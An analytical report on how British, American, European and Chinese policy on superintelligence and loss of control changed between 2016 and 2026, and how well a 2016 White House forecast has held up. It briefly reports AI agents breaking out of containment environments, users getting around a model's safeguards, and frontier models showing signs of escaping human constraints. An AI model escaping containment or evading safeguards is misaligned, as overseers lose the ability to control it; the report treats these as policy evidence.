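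Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that some experts thought AGI possible by 2030 and that the danger lay in "failing to think enough". The institute had tested more than 30 models and would distribute up to £15 million for alignment research, while the government was putting about £500 million into a unit to support British AI companies. Leong did not recognise a threat of extinction and offered neither a ban nor an inquiry.

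Later that month Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the House that a moratorium would be unenforceable. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, he supported Harding's commission and asked for a consultation on regulating general AI. He pointed out that the institute could test models only with companies' agreement, and wanted the government to consider making these tests compulsory.

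On 3 February, Tarassenko again asked for an expert group to study the approach of superintelligence. Leong replied that the institute already tested for dangers such as "autonomous self-replication and deception" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same exchange, Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, said most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and asked how small British firms could win more government contracts.

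The strongest language from a British government came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He proposed an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks, which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that he wanted international principles before a British AI bill. The domestic law that Labour had promised in 2024 would therefore be delayed further.

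### "Super intelligence" in Washington

American officials became more worried about AI in 2026, but mostly about who might use it. In March, according to people involved cited by the Wilson Center, leaders of the AI company Anthropic told the White House that their new system, Mythos, was an "unstoppable weapon". In June the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the system after some of the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. An executive order that month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, praised deregulation for a paragraph, then acknowledged "new national security considerations" from advanced AI.

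Export controls may help keep a weapon out of the wrong hands, but they do nothing about the separate danger of a machine that nobody can stop if it is already running in the United States.

In September Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", and promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). On 29 September he signed an order to replace the old term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the country in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

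The order applies to federal agencies' websites, reports and public statements. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, contrasted the new name with the meaning of superintelligence that Bostrom popularised. The new usage covers all AI, including a department's spam filter. This makes official documents harder to compare, because a search for "super intelligence" will now find every American one on AI. Officials also have no plain term for what the White House described in 2016, unless they go back to "General AI" or make up another.

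### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union included loss of control in the AI Act of 2024. In a recital on the risks of general-purpose models, lawmakers used the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and also listed models that might copy themselves or train other models. The European Parliament had cut Delvaux's warning about control from a recital in 2017. The 2024 recital restored the subject but did not mention the survival of the species.

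A recital only helps courts interpret a law, but the AI Act also has binding articles. These require companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act is therefore the first major EU text in this report to be classed as "given a measure". Its definition of AI also drops the phrase "designed by humans", which in the expert group's 2018 draft had seemed to exclude systems designed by other AI systems.

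The closest thing to a warning in the 2017 plan from China's State Council was the obscure phrase "robot alienation". In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

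The essay is clearer than anything in the Chinese documents of 2017 to 2019, but it isn't a government plan and assigns no tasks to ministries. A fair comparison with 2017 would need a new plan from the State Council. Still, the earlier Chinese warning about superintelligence came from research institutes and companies, which have far less authority than a Party journal.

### What prompted the changes

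New models are the best explanation for the European rules. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI mainly by its uses and contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during negotiations that were still under way when ChatGPT appeared. New models probably also influenced the American research plan of 2023, since it cited GPT-4, which was then two months old. But the administration had asked for public comments in February 2022, before ChatGPT, and most of the roughly 60 responses already dealt with ethics or safety.

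Warnings mattered more in Britain. In January 2026 peers repeatedly quoted a statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". In 2016 the people who asked Parliament to consider this risk were mostly academics and staff of small non-profits. By 2026 a minister who feared ridicule could also cite the chief of MI5, who had responded to the objection that such risks belong in Hollywood films.

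Campaigners helped bring these warnings to Parliament. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick mentioned its briefings. Several speakers used the same quotations, so not all the peers who expressed alarm had reached that view independently.

The obvious reason American officials stopped writing about existential risk is the change of president. None of the above explains it, and the better models and more frequent warnings between 2023 and 2025 should have had the opposite effect. Trump's officials wanted to win the AI race and remove regulations, and they kept the research on controlling AI because it served defence. In Britain the Conservatives founded the institute and Labour kept it, so a change of government made much less difference there.

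The *Qiushi* essay is the hardest change to explain. It cited the behaviour of frontier models, which may be the real reason for the change, but Party journals do not publish the discussions behind their articles. Chinese scientists had asked for research on superintelligence as early as 2019, and they may have persuaded someone senior in the seven years since.

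## Whether the reasoning of 2016 held up

In October 2016 the White House argued that the government should adopt nearly the same policies whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified, and forecast that General AI was at least decades away. The policy argument works for cheap, general measures but not for specialised ones that take a long time. The forecast has held for ten years so far, but several of the reasons behind it are no longer valid.

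### When one policy fits both cases

The argument holds only for measures that are the best choice under both assumptions. Let *J* be the net benefit of a measure if the fears are justified, and *U* its net benefit if they are not, each compared with doing without it. Let *p* be the probability that the fears are justified. The expected benefit is then

*pJ* + (1 − *p*)*U*

If a measure would do more good than harm whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified, officials can adopt it without settling that argument. If it would do more good than harm only if the fears are justified, officials have to estimate how likely that is. Suppose a measure wastes 1 unit of money if the fears are unjustified and saves 50 if they are justified. It is worth adopting if the probability that they are justified is above 1/51, or about 2%.

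The National Science and Technology Council was in effect claiming that hardly any useful measures are of the second kind, but it did not go through a list of measures to check. Here are four:

| Measure | If the fears are unjustified | If the fears are justified | Same policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety research | Worth funding, because ordinary systems also need to be reliable | Worth funding on a much larger scale | Yes on whether to fund it, no on how much |
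| Privacy rules | Worth having | Worth having, but little help against loss of control | Yes |
| Monitoring of milestones | Worth its small cost, for planning about jobs and foreign competition | Essential, because other precautions depend on warning | Yes |
| Emergency powers over AI developers | Probably not worth the cost to investment and the risk of abuse | Possibly the most valuable of the four | No |

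Sceptics also wanted safety research. In its sceptical response to the White House, which MIRI reprinted, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence called safety research "urgently needed" and asked for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering. But a sceptic has little reason to fund ways of confining software that rewrites itself, so the two sides would agree to fund safety research but disagree about how much to spend and on what.

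Privacy rules pass easily, but they are a poor example of the council's idea that work on present risks builds capacity for later ones. Auditing hospital records will make an inspector better at examining a company's computers, but it won't help much in judging whether a program would resist being switched off.

The council could justify monitoring without mentioning superintelligence, because it wanted "early warning of important changes arising elsewhere" in case American policy had to change. Even so, the monitoring most likely lapsed within a year or so. The council had told officials to give fears about superintelligence little weight, and if those fears are unjustified, missing a milestone does little harm. Officials therefore had no strong reason to keep up the work when the administration changed.

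Emergency powers would let a government order a company to stop training an AI system or take one offline. They might be useful in ordinary accidents, such as the theft of a powerful hacking tool, but investors would worry about them and a vindictive official could use them against a company he disliked. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A deliberate slowdown would be even harder to justify if the fears are unfounded, because people would wait years longer for new medicines and get nothing in return.

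In 2026, American officials were still unwilling to require government approval for powerful new AI models. Nonzero's newsletter *this weeks taco* quoted a planned executive order on voluntary government reviews of these models. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Whether someone finds that reckless or sensible will depend on how likely they think loss of control is.

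### What waiting can cost

Timing is a further difficulty for the council's argument. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a government needs eight years to pass a law, set up an agency, hire people who understand the technology and rehearse for an emergency, but clear warning of a dangerous system comes four years before the system itself. If the government waits for the warning, its institutions will be half built when it needs them. To finish on time, it would have to start four years before the warning, when the evidence was still unclear.

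If building the necessary institutions takes *B* years and the warning comes *W* years before the danger, a government that waits for the warning will have done *W*/*B* of the work when the danger arrives, or all of it if *W* is at least *B*. A half-built institution may be much less than half as useful as a finished one. For example, an agency with 200 inspectors can do little to prevent a catastrophe if it has no legal right to enter a data centre.

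In this example, waiting would do no harm if people had thirty years' warning, and Obama had assumed three to five decades. For precautions that take a long time, then, the policy argument does depend on a forecast of how much notice people will get, though not on a forecast of when General AI will arrive.

Nobody knows the real values of *B* and *W*. In 2016 researchers told the council that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods of controlling AI take as long, four years' warning would be far too short. Governments can do some things faster. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute within a year of ChatGPT's release, though the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024 have taken much longer.

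Some evidence suggests that governments can get little notice. After AI agents broke out of the environments meant to contain them in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, said that the issues had gone "from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks". Arnold wanted the government to have the means to respond "in place before the next major incident". Researchers had already been writing about confinement for years, so governments arguably had a long warning. But it was not clear enough to make them prepare, and such a warning is of little use to a government that has decided to wait for a clear one.

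### A defence of the council

The council could reply that early rules might have aimed at the wrong technology. The most famous AI system of 2016 was AlphaGo, which improved by playing games against itself. Legislators with AlphaGo in mind might have regulated programs that learn from rewards and exempted those that learn from text, as the chatbots of the 2020s first did. This mistake is realistic, because the European Parliament wanted a register of advanced robots in 2017, and its definition of them seemed to require a physical body.

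General capacity, however, was worth building whatever happened. A government with good engineers on its staff and computers for testing can respond to a technology that nobody predicted. It could also have drawn on a decade of research instead of having to start that research in an emergency.

This is a good argument against detailed rules for AGI, and Cotton-Barratt, who was worried about AGI, gave British MPs similar advice. It is less convincing against precautions that do not require predicting the technology, such as a duty on companies to report serious accidents or a plan for who takes decisions in a crisis. The argument also assumes that the government will build the general capacity. By 2019, American agencies had little to report on long-term safety.

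### The three milestones

The researchers whom officials consulted in 2016 named three kinds of progress that might show General AI was approaching. Two of them have happened.

The council's example of *transfer learning* was a translation model that could quickly learn new language pairs, or Russian poetry. Google researchers achieved part of this within weeks. In November 2016 they reported that a system trained to translate between Japanese and English, and between Korean and English, could also translate between Japanese and Korean without any examples of that pair. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, could do many new tasks when given a few examples in its instructions. An ordinary chatbot in 2026 can translate a Chinese contract into French and then write a poem about it in Russian. The quality of the poem is debatable, but the chatbot goes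 beyond the milestone because it needs no extra training for either task.

The second milestone was a single method that could do the work of several. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design that they first used for translation. Engineers have since used transformers for text, images, speech, computer code and the control of robots. Developers still add other techniques, including training by reward, but the council asked only for one method that covered a larger domain than before, and transformers met that standard several years ago.

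The third was a robot as good as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning, and no such robot exists. In August 2026 San Franciscans could hire a humanoid from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). But people in the company's offices operate the robots remotely. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) puts the November price at $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots or $100 for a single visit. It also reports that when a reporter tried the service, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early on the first visit. On the second it cleaned more smoothly but left taps dripping and knocked things over. The company said its robot could vacuum and mop without help, but to make a bed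 or fold laundry, it had to copy a human pilot's movements.

A Chinese robot, the SeeLight S1, looked more capable in a demonstration. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, described it fetching bread, heating chicken and serving breakfast in under eight minutes. But the demonstration took place in a model apartment, which is much easier to work in than a stranger's kitchen, and the robot's makers had only just begun testing the first 100 robots in households.

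A difference in training data probably explains much of the gap between chatbots and cleaning robots. Chatbots learned from web pages and digitised books, but MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that no such archive records how hard to press on a mop. Tau sells its cleaning cheaply so that it can collect that information in customers' homes.

In 2016 it would have been reasonable to expect all three kinds of progress to come at roughly similar speeds, but AI became far more general at mental work while remaining clumsy at physical work. The robot was therefore a poor warning sign for General AI as the council defined it, since mopping takes little cognitive ability. The robot has still not arrived, so officials who watched only for it would have had no warning even if a program had surpassed them at their own desk jobs.

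### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a measure closer to what the council needed. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. METR has measured it mainly on software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

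Specialists have struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026, when the best model could handle tasks of about five hours, Cotra forecast that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher in case progress was speeding up. Within weeks, METR estimated a new model at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low.

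The trend in these numbers is more reliable than any single estimate. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

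A long horizon also does not mean that a model can replace a worker for that long, because half the attempts at tasks of that length fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For example, a program might pass all its tests and still be too badly organised for a company to use.

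Models are weakest where nobody can easily check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers, but it is hard to apply to decisions such as which research project to start, because the results may take years to appear.

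### Self-improvement and secrecy

The council doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, or even possible. None has happened, but AI may have begun to speed up AI research, which is the first step in the argument for one. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company.

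Even a doubling of the pace would be compatible with the council's alternative, in which machine intelligence keeps growing gradually. An explosion would require each improvement to make the next one come faster. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

The public cannot examine most of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster. The council's warning about growing secrecy was one of its best predictions, and it counts against Recommendation 12, which relied on companies' goodwill.

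### What officials could reasonably have forecast

"At least decades" was a reasonable central estimate given the evidence available in 2016, whether or not it came true. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, told the White House that superhuman, broadly intelligent machines were decades away and might never exist. Most respondents to surveys at the time also gave dates decades ahead, and nobody could describe a clear route to General AI.

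Experts surveyed in 2016 predicted the next few years of progress on narrow AI tasks slightly better than chance. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the predictions from the larger 2016 survey. The forecasts implied that nine milestones would be reached by March 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had been. The respondents' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, was 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Moving all the predicted dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so the respondents had no strong overall tendency to expect narrow advances too early or too late.

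The cover letter's confidence is harder to defend than the central estimate, since the council itself cited the poor record of long-range forecasts. The council also warned readers not to extrapolate from success at one task to a machine with much broader abilities. That was good advice about AlphaGo but poor guidance on programs that learned to predict text, because predicting text turned out to require some skill at many other tasks.

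Hibbard, for one, read the same evidence differently. In November 2016 he noted that the richest technology companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people do, and he expected such machines to become constant companions. ChatGPT appeared six years later. His prediction shows that an informed reader in 2016 could have seen conversation as the development to watch, though one good prediction doesn't make him a reliable forecaster.

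### Whether the forecast was right

How much of the forecast has already failed depends on the definition of AGI:

| Definition | Reached by December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single system that does many unrelated kinds of mental work | Yes | Chatbots translate, write software and answer legal questions |
| The council's: at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks | No | Models still do worse than people at some work that needs judgement |
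| The 2016 survey's: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | No | Housecleaning is enough to rule it out |

The first definition is too weak to be what the council meant, though many people in 2016 would have called a system that met it general. By the council's own definition, General AI did not arrive within ten years. But "at least decades" means twenty years or more, so it is too early to say whether the full forecast was right.

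Recent forecasts vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters). Respondents forecast when AI would meet a demanding standard: a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

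If those dates are about right, the council was right too. But the panel may be too cautious. It expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks models could finish 80% of the time would be three to four hours long. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes.

Other forecasters expect large changes much sooner. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one researcher's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Fully automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This falls short of AGI, since a company also needs people to choose what to build. These forecasts are unstable too. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) records that researchers at the same organisation moved their AGI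 dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier again.

The cover letter is easier to judge because it gave a number of years. Holdren and Smith would be wrong only if general AI arrived before October 2036, and even then they could say they had called it very unlikely, not impossible. The panel's figures suggest a chance of somewhat less than 20% by then, under a definition stricter than the council's in some ways and looser in others.
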